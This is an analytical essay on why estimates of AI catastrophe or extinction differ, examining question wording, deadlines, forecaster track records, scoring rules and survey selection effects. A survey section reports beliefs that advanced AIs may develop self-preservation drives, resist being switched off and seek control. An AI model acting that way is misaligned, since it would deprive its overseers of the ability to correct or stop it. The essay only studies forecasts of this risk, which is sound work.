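The median LEAP expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe rises from 0.3% by 2030 to 5% by 2100, an increase of 2.9 units of log-odds. This is a bigger change than the one from asking about catastrophe instead of extinction.

Journalists easily lose the deadline attached to an estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reported Hubinger's figure as more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to about 2036. But the summary at the top of the article refers to AI possibly wiping out humanity "this decade", which ends in 2030 at the latest. According to Harford, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. In that form, his figure has no deadline.

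The period an estimate covers can matter a lot. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over a decade would imply about 54% by 2100, while 5% by 2100 would imply roughly 0.7% per decade. Few forecasters believe the rate is constant, since most expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of AI that can outperform people. Someone who gives 10% for the next ten years might give only 12% for the century because they think the worst will be over after that decade.

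Matching the deadlines can also make a disagreement larger. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is fairly close to the median LEAP expert's 5%, but his figure is for everyone dying within ten years, while the 5% is for a tenth of humanity dying by the end of the century. The panel's nearest comparable figure is 2% by 2050, which is for a less extreme event and allows fourteen more years. Hubinger's estimate is at least 1.7 units above that, and further still above whatever the median expert would say about everyone dying within ten years.

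### On what assumptions

LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, a difference of 1.7 units. With no assumption about the pace of progress, they put it at 5%. If one person gave all three estimates and thought progress could only be slow or rapid, they would be giving rapid progress about a three in eight chance. Insider.gr reports that experts' and superforecasters' estimates both roughly doubled under rapid progress, which would put the superforecasters near 5%.

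So the superforecasters stay at about half the experts' figure with or without the assumption. Something similar happened after the 2022 tournament, when the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The distance between them shrank from 2.2 units to 1.8. If the two groups had disagreed mainly about whether AGI was coming, stipulating it should have closed most of the gap. (The follow-up wording was looser, without a definition of extinction, so the comparison is rough.)

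Expected dates for AGI differ a great deal. The safety leaders' median year is 2033, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050, though the two surveys define AGI differently. But among the safety leaders, the correlation between earlier dates and higher risk estimates was only 0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

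Some optimistic forecasts must also allow for governments banning or restricting the technology, as commenters on Hanania's article pointed out. The LEAP responses support this. Some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Suppose a forecaster thinks unregulated AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and regulated AI a 0.5% chance, and she is 85% sure that governments will regulate. Her overall estimate is 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 0.5%, or about 1.9%. Someone who shares her view of the technology but is sure governments won't regulate would estimate 10%. An official would be wrong to cite her 1.9% as a reason not to regulate AI, since it is low mainly because she expects regulation.

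Kestin and Soares removed this ambiguity when they adapted the 2023 question for a Harvard audience in March 2026, telling people to assume that companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after he spoke about the book, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The higher numbers cannot be attributed to the added condition alone, because the audience had chosen to attend a lecture with the book's title, more than two years of AI progress had passed since the original survey, and respondents chose from a set of ranges instead of filling in a blank.

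### How people have to answer

Ranges like these can hide large disagreements among people with low estimates. The lowest range at Harvard was "under 5%", which would have included both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% from the tournament, though these are 2.1 units apart. Each range also had a description, such as "possible but unlikely" for 20–40%, so some people may have chosen a range for its description rather than its numbers.

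By far the largest effect of this kind appeared in a survey of the general public about human extinction, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison. The second figure is 750,000 times smaller, a distance of 13.6 units. That is slightly more than the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the tournament's participants.

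The examples and the odds format changed together, so we can't tell from the result which of them caused the difference. People mostly see percentages for things like elections, where 5% is small, and odds for lotteries. Someone who only means "possible but very unlikely" has to translate that into whichever scale they are given.

How much this affects people who know the subject is less clear. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee writing in a personal capacity expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had settled views beforehand, and on superforecasters, who are used to converting between odds and percentages. A critic replied that even an effect a thousand times weaker would leave room for a very large error. Nobody had run the experiment on either group at the time of this exchange.

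Tournament participants also saw other people's estimates before they gave their own. The background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the probability of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and stayed below it. Judging by their median of 0.38%, the superforecasters mostly ignored the list, but the suspicion is harder to dismiss for the experts' 3%.

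The newest polls ask for verbal ratings instead of probabilities, which makes them nearly useless for measuring the spread, since a "moderate" risk could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 30% called it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% called it somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. Nearly half also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports a September 2026 poll in which 17% of American adults said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% called the risk substantial and 26% called it moderate.

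### How much disagreement is left

Each change to the question moves the same group's median by a measurable amount:

| Change in the question | Who answered | Change in median | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From extinction to catastrophe, by 2100 | Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% to 2.13% | 1.7 |
| From extinction to catastrophe, by 2100 | Tournament AI experts | 3% to 12% | 1.5 |
| From 2030 to 2100, for a catastrophe | LEAP experts | 0.3% to 5% | 2.9 |
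| From slow to rapid AI progress, by 2100 | LEAP experts | 2% to 10% | 1.7 |
| From odds to percentages | General public | 1 in 15 million to 5% | 13.6 |

These shifts are large enough to explain much of the distance between groups. The two ends of the earlier table, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the safety leaders' 25%, are 4.5 units apart. When superforecasters were asked about a catastrophe instead, for LEAP in 2026, their median was 2.4%, which reduces the distance to 2.6 units. If they also assume rapid progress, as most safety leaders already do, their estimate rises to about 5% and the distance falls to 1.8 units, or 40% of the original.

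The assumption of rapid progress should perhaps not count towards that reduction, because the groups disagree about whether progress will be rapid. If it is left out, nearly 60% of the gap remains. But the questions still don't match exactly. The safety leaders' figure includes takeovers in which most people live and causes other than AI, and removing those would lower it.

Groups that answer an identical question still differ, but by less. In 2022 the AI experts were 1.8 units above the superforecasters on catastrophe, and in 2026 LEAP's experts were 0.8 above. Almost all of the narrowing came from the experts, whose median fell from 12% to 5%, while the superforecasters' barely moved. The 2022 tournament had about thirty AI experts and LEAP recruited its own, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less worried as AI improved.

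Differences in the question explain much less of the disagreement between individuals. The 59 safety leaders read the same sentence in the same month, and their answers ran from 5% to 95%, or 5.9 units. Some of that range comes from people defining disempowerment differently, but a definition that moves an estimate by a unit or two cannot explain all of it. The tournament specified its event down to the number of survivors, and answers still ranged from one in a million to 37%. Even the four AI models behind AIRO, given the same event and deadline, were 1.7 units apart for 2050.

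Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a critique they reposted in October 2026, that no validated model or method supports any of these estimates. Their objection gives the most reason to discount the remaining gap between estimates at the bottom of the range. One in a million and one in ten thousand are 4.6 units apart, but if the choice between odds and percentages can move people by 13.6, a forecaster may give either number while holding the same view of the world. The objection is much weaker between 5% and 70%, because people use such numbers every day, and someone who says 70% expects doom while someone who says 5% does not.

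## Whether forecasting skill explains the spread

When superforecasters and AI experts answer the same question about doom, the superforecasters usually give the lower number, and they are the group with a proven record. That suggests an argument for believing the lower estimates:

1. Superforecasters give more accurate probabilities than AI experts do.
2. Their accuracy carries over to unprecedented events that may be decades away, such as human extinction caused by AI.
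3. Superforecasters give AI doom a lower probability than AI experts do.
4. So the lower probabilities are more likely to be right.

Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that he usually justifies disagreeing with experts by pointing to their bad incentives or weak grasp of statistics, but that neither excuse applied to the tournament.

### What the record covers

The evidence for superforecasters' skill comes mainly from a competition that Tetlock's volunteers entered, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that over four years and more than 400 questions, the average Brier scores (lower is better) of Tetlock's programme were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals. The rivals included other research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

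This is strong evidence that the skill exists, but it doesn't compare superforecasters with scientists on the scientists' own subject. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, is cautious about that comparison. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said the competition showed that ordinary people could be as accurate as experts, or maybe more accurate, in some domains.

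IARPA also asked only about events that specialists thought 10% to 90% likely, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013. It wanted to find out who was good at forecasting, so it avoided questions that were hopeless or trivial.

### The 2025 accuracy study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports results for the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. There were 38 of these out of 172 by the institute's count, which apparently treats each date or part of a question separately. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

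Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had almost the same accuracy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations of individual scores, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance between the 50th percentile and the 57th. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile, so the similar accuracy of superforecasters and experts does not mean that participants lacked skill.

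Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The Brier score barely separates forecasters on such events. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was only weak evidence that even this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

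A year earlier, Karger had expected "muddled" results. He told Rodriguez and Harris that participants who disagreed about long-run risk had given surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. If everyone predicts much the same thing for 2024, events that year can't show who is right about 2100.

The institute also found that, across all participants, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

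Perhaps skill on short-run questions has nothing to do with judging doom. Or 38 questions may measure skill too poorly to reveal a real link. If only 30% of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation of −0.25 between skill and worry would show up as about −0.14, which chance alone could produce among 169 people. The study counts against a strong tendency for the best forecasters to give low numbers, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

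### What the superforecasters got wrong about AI

On AI, the two groups were not level. Four of the resolved questions concerned AI's test results, and the institute reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
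| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but each result surprised the superforecasters two to four times as much. If the four results were independent, an observer who had trusted the groups equally would now favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. That figure is too high, because all four results reflect the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as one surprise, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

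The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which may partly explain why the overall scores were so close.

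How much the mistaken AI forecasts count against a low p(doom) depends on what caused the mistakes. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. A forecaster who chose 0.4% because she expected AI to disappoint again should now raise her estimate. But if her reason was that no AI could easily reach everyone on remote islands, the Olympiad result gives her no reason to change it.

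The first kind of correction is probably worth little, because asking everyone in the tournament's follow-up survey to assume AGI by 2070 closed only a small part of the gap between the groups.

Superforecasters have since come to expect AI progress at least as fast as experts do. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive if it arrived this century. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Yet 70% of superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next twenty years, against 58% of experts. That summer, superforecasters' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was still about half the experts'. Expecting slow progress therefore explains little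 of the remaining gap. The superforecasters could still be wrong about the danger, since people often keep a conclusion after giving up the forecast that first led them to it.

A sharper test is due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the tournament's judge for this question, would affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave 9%. If he does, the odds in the experts' favour should rise by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, they should fall by a factor of only 1.09.

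### Whether the skill reaches rare events

Tetlock himself doubts that superforecasters' skill extends very far into rare events. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his colleagues had called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it can't handle extreme events. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock and his co-authors replied that they had never designed it for such events. They agreed that its power to improve probabilities probably falls towards zero as events become rarer, and added that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the method stops helping, because no one has tested superforecasting teams on such risks.

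Their paper describes skill as the ability to raise an alarm about real threats without raising too many false ones. By its rough estimates, a superforecaster who catches half of the real threats raises false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster who catches the same share. If half of all cases are real threats, about 76% of the superforecaster's alarms are correct, against 62% of the ordinary forecaster's. If only one case in a thousand is real, the superforecaster is right in about one alarm in 320 and the ordinary forecaster in about one in 620. The superforecaster's alarms are still about twice as likely to be correct, but nearly all of them are false, so neither forecaster gets much chance to learn from experience. The 16% and 31% figures come from the kind of question IARPA asked and may not hold for rare events.

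Karger sees reasons to trust each group. Superforecasters have a track record, but they earned it in ordinary times, and if AI is changing the world quickly, perhaps only people working at the frontier of AI understand what is coming. He also told Rodriguez and Harris that the true risk need not lie between the two groups' estimates. If people can't tell one in a million from one in a billion, and call both 1%, the real risk could be lower than either group believes.

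### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

If short-run skill cannot justify a forecast of doom, the forecast needs some other justification. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none exists. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a probability is by induction from similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers, and even an unusual political event, such as Greece leaving the euro, resembles earlier broken agreements. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as precedents for AI doom. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these precedents about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligence and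 whether people would lose control of it.

Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, though it has never happened, because they have counted thousands of small impacts, and physics links an asteroid's energy both to how often one that size arrives and to the damage it would do. No comparable theory covers technological progress or governments' responses to it.

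That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone who forecasts elections well has not earned our trust about alien landings. They add that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks, and support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F had the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

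Much of this difficulty comes from having F and G forecast different events, so that luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 are enough under either rule. If the organisers use only events whose true probability is below 1%, where F and G disagree, roughly 1,000 are enough. Even fewer are needed to detect someone who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events. After 300 such events fail to happen, the evidence favours a forecaster who said one in a million by about 20 to 1. Such exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but a test would have to use events like asteroid strikes and coups, which brings back the first problem of whether accuracy on those carries over to AI.

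The essay also argues that scoring rules push people's estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for a mistaken 0% is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster will lean towards the high end of her range. This distorts estimates less than it might seem, because the estimate with the best expected score is also the probability she should act on. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5%, that estimate is about 2.5%.

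Narayanan and Kapoor would still choose superforecasters' numbers over AI experts' if they had to, because earlier research found that specialists forecast worse than trained generalists. The 2025 study has since weakened that reason, because superforecasters and experts tied overall and the experts did better on AI.

The best reply is that people can score forecasts of the steps on the way to doom. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that nuclear escalation also has hardly any precedents, yet forecasts about war can be useful. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their forecast was 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade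 Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

With AI, the same approach means asking forecasters about benchmark scores, cyberattacks and accidents, and seeing who was consistently surprised. By that standard the superforecasters of 2022 look worse than the experts, so the reply does not help the argument for low estimates.

Forecasts of smaller events can also expose a mistake in someone's p(doom) before anything happens. The Metaculus employee imagines a person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if the attack occurred. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to her risk, which is ten times her total estimate. She has to change at least one of the three.

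Simply extrapolating from smaller harms is a less reliable guide to extinction risk. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that AI has so far caused very few deaths, so projecting from them would probably give a very low chance of extinction. That estimate would reflect today's AI, but the worry is about later systems. Forecasters disagree about how small disasters relate to human extinction, and a good score on predicting small disasters doesn't settle that disagreement.

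Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the reply, agreeing that a good record on AI milestones is evidence about future milestone forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, points out that such records are still short and lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Scoring people on how well they predict each other

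The tournament's organisers wanted to measure skill without waiting decades, so they used intersubjective accuracy, or how well a person predicts other participants' forecasts. Reciprocal scoring rewards this accuracy and relies on careful forecasters expecting one another to look for the true answer.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict events under an ordinary scoring rule, on questions that would later resolve. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group that was not rewarded for accuracy.

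An experiment on ordinary questions cannot establish everything the method depends on. The paper gives the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody gains by switching alone. Only the last answer remains stable if Anna always works hard, the others know that one of the three does, and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer. That last belief is doubtful for AI doom, because the two groups' medians were still almost ten times apart after four months of discussion.

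The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the tournament participants with the best intersubjective accuracy, meaning those who best predicted other participants' forecasts, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not just AI. They may have understood the arguments best. Or their own views may have been closer to the median, which would have helped them guess it because people tend to assume that others think as they do.

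The scoring may also penalize overestimates more than underestimates. Suppose the median estimate is 1%. A pessimist who believes 20% might guess that others say 5%, and an optimist who believes 0.01% might guess 0.1%. The optimist's error is larger in log-odds. But if the score is the squared gap between the probabilities, as in the prize rule that Karger and colleagues recommend, the pessimist's penalty is about twenty times as large. People with low estimates would then look more skilled even if they understood other people less well.

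In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues advise treating such measures as imperfect proxies until they prove useful, for example by predicting actual events. The only check against events so far doesn't support the pattern, because the participants who were most accurate about the world were neither more nor less worried than the rest. The measure will be harder to use in later tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants can now easily guess what others will say from the published medians, so estimates could converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

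### Skilled forecasters with high numbers

Better forecasters gave lower numbers in the tournament, but by Alexander's account the better forecasters on his own team gave higher ones. If skill alone determined whose estimate is right, the tournament would show that Kokotajlo's 70% is far too high, and the AI 2027 team would show that Alexander's 20% is too low.

The superforecasters in the tournament may not represent superforecasters in general. Three whom Karger invited refused because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy the questions. Their refusals suggest that the median for all superforecasters could be lower than the tournament's 0.38%.

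Other forecasters with strong records are more worried. A commenter discussing the tournament on the Effective Altruism Forum listed those whom Alexander had singled out for doing well in his own forecasting contests. They included Lifland's team Samotsvety, the combined forecast of Metaculus users and, less certainly, the forecaster Peter Wildeford. All three gave AI a higher chance of causing catastrophe or extinction than the average superforecaster did, though the commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample from one community. The Metaculus forecast for an AI catastrophe was 6% in summer 2022, nearly three times the tournament superforecasters' figure, but Alexander suspected that the site attracts people who already worry about such risks.

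AI models now also have good short-run forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems roughly match the superforecasters' median on this benchmark of forecasting questions. The models on the institute's AIRO dashboard rated an AI catastrophe far more likely than human superforecasters did, though these may not be the systems tested on ForecastBench.

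## Whether expertise in AI explains the spread

Knowledge of AI may explain why some people are worried and others aren't, if forecasting skill doesn't. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters may give low estimates because they know too little about extinction risks, or that the experts may be biased and rate the risks too high.

### Who counts as an expert

"AI expert" covers several occupations. Machine-learning researchers build or study systems that learn from data, and few of them have thought at length about the long-term effects of AI. Alignment researchers think about those effects for a living. Risk specialists study the harms AI might cause, and many are lawyers, security analysts or policy advisers.

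Economists who study how AI will affect growth and jobs may have to take the probability of doom from others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth under the threat of extinction, acknowledges that its probabilities are rough guesses only vaguely linked to experts' beliefs.

People with nearly the same training disagree enormously. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, for their work on neural networks. The same paper lists LeCun at a confident 0% and Hinton at about 50%. Even if LeCun's figure were 1%, the two would be 4.6 units of log-odds apart, about as far as the tournament's superforecasters were from the safety leaders. (Hinton has also called 10% "not unreasonable", which would reduce the distance to 2.4.)

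Alignment researchers are no more united. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, an older survey, was sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies. When asked how much existential risk comes from humanity not doing enough technical safety research, staff of Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a median of 80%, and everyone else gave a median of 10%. The 80% is a rough figure because only five people identified themselves as the institute's staff. Still, the gap is 3.6 units of log-odds, twice the distance between AI experts and superforecasters on the 2022 tournament's question about catastrophe.

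### Field's survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines whether experts who doubt the danger have encountered the arguments for it. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

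The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control.

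| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

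Average answers hardly differ by occupation on whether AIs will want to preserve themselves. They differ most on whether people could switch such an AI off and whether the risks are overstated. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

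Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

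People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but this correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The statements also measure agreement rather than probability. Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

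### Whether knowledge or worry comes first

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further, citing the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to safety ideas than others. If so, sceptics who learned more would become more worried.

The same correlation would appear if worry led people to read about the subject. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman was leaving both because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoys and because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone. A survey taken in a few years would find him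 both knowledgeable and worried, but he was worried before he changed fields.

Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, describes the same thing from the other side. He had avoided reading about the risk because he feared it would force him to face moral responsibilities he would rather not have. He compares this to never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. During those years he would have scored low on both familiarity and concern, and his low concern would have partly caused his low familiarity.

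Familiarity with Field's terms may also reflect contact with a particular community more than understanding. "Coherent extrapolated volition", which 77% of his respondents barely recognised, is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Someone could think hard about AI risk for years without needing the term. In the survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, so many people accepted the central example of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

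An experiment could separate these explanations, and Field included a small one. He randomly assigned each respondent a passage to read. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. People became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, and each read for less than five minutes, so the experiment could only have detected a very large effect.

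Longer study has not made sceptics agree with worried people either. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a later project in which 22 people on opposite sides each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question and came to understand one another's arguments, but converged very little. That is hard to explain if the sceptics disagreed only because they had not heard the worried side's arguments.

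The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Knowing about neural networks is no reason to expect a nuclear war, so something more general than knowledge of AI must explain at least part of the difference between high and low estimates. It could be a view of how fragile the world is, or a habit of giving bigger numbers.

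### How worry can raise a field's median

If worry leads people to enter a field, the field's median will be higher than its knowledge alone would support. Take 1,000 graduates who have all heard the same arguments and come to different conclusions. Some of them go into safety work, and the more worried they are, the more likely they are to do so. Others go into capability work, which makes AI more powerful, and for them the pattern is reversed. The numbers here are invented:

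| Estimate of doom | Graduates | Enter safety work | Enter capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 | 160 |
| 5% | 300 | 12 | 90 |
| 20% | 200 | 24 | 30 |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **20%** | **1%** |

The median safety worker puts the probability at 20% and the median capability worker at 1%, a gap of 3.2 in natural log-odds, though neither group knows anything the other doesn't. If a journalist reported that "safety experts put the risk at 20%," the figure would reflect those experts' choice of career rather than any special knowledge.

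Now suppose that safety workers learn something from their work that ought to double anyone's odds of doom. Their median estimate rises from 20% to 33%. If all 1,000 graduates had learned it, their median would have risen from 5% to about 10%. The field's knowledge therefore supports an estimate of about 10%, and the other 23 points come from who joined. Safety workers could also learn something reassuring and still sound alarmed. If it halved the odds, their median would be 11%. If all the graduates had learned it too, theirs would be under 3%.

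The opposite mistake is to throw out the experts' estimate because they were worried when they started. In the example, the experts learned something that doubled the odds, so an outsider at 5% should move to about 10%. To decide how far to move, the outsider needs to know how much the experts' estimates changed after they entered the field, and surveying each expert only once can't measure that.

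### Who answers the surveys

Besides their expertise, the tournament's experts had closer ties than its superforecasters to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruist meetup, according to a passage from the tournament report that a commenter quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Also, about 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk.

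Those shares allow a rough limit on the distortion. Suppose the 42% applied to the AI experts too, and that everyone who had been to a meetup gave a higher number than everyone who hadn't. The median expert would then be at about the 86th percentile of the experts who hadn't been to one, whose own median could be far below the published 3%. Under the same assumption, the median superforecaster would be at only the 55th percentile of the superforecasters who hadn't been to one, so leaving out those who had would barely change the published superforecaster median. The two sets of estimates surely overlap, and the 42% covers specialists on nuclear war, disease and climate as well as AI. We also don't know whether people went to meetups because they were worried or became worried there.

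Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%). One commenter on the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were especially open to unorthodox ideas, since arguing with strangers about the end of the world is more unusual for a professor than for a hobby forecaster. Nobody tested the participants' personalities, so this remains a guess.

The February 2026 survey of safety leaders, whose median estimate was 25%, drew more pointed objections. One critic wrote that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster to read, and then polled them. He guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of the thinking on the subject. The organisers replied that attendees had voted on which memos to feature and that many had probably answered before reading them. But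 they agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously, and they warn of this in their write-up.

It is less clear which way a broader guest list would have moved the median. A second critic thought leading voices were missing from several groups, including academic machine-learning researchers, who would probably have lowered it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and campaigners for a pause, who would probably have raised it. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms and doubt that AGI is near tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

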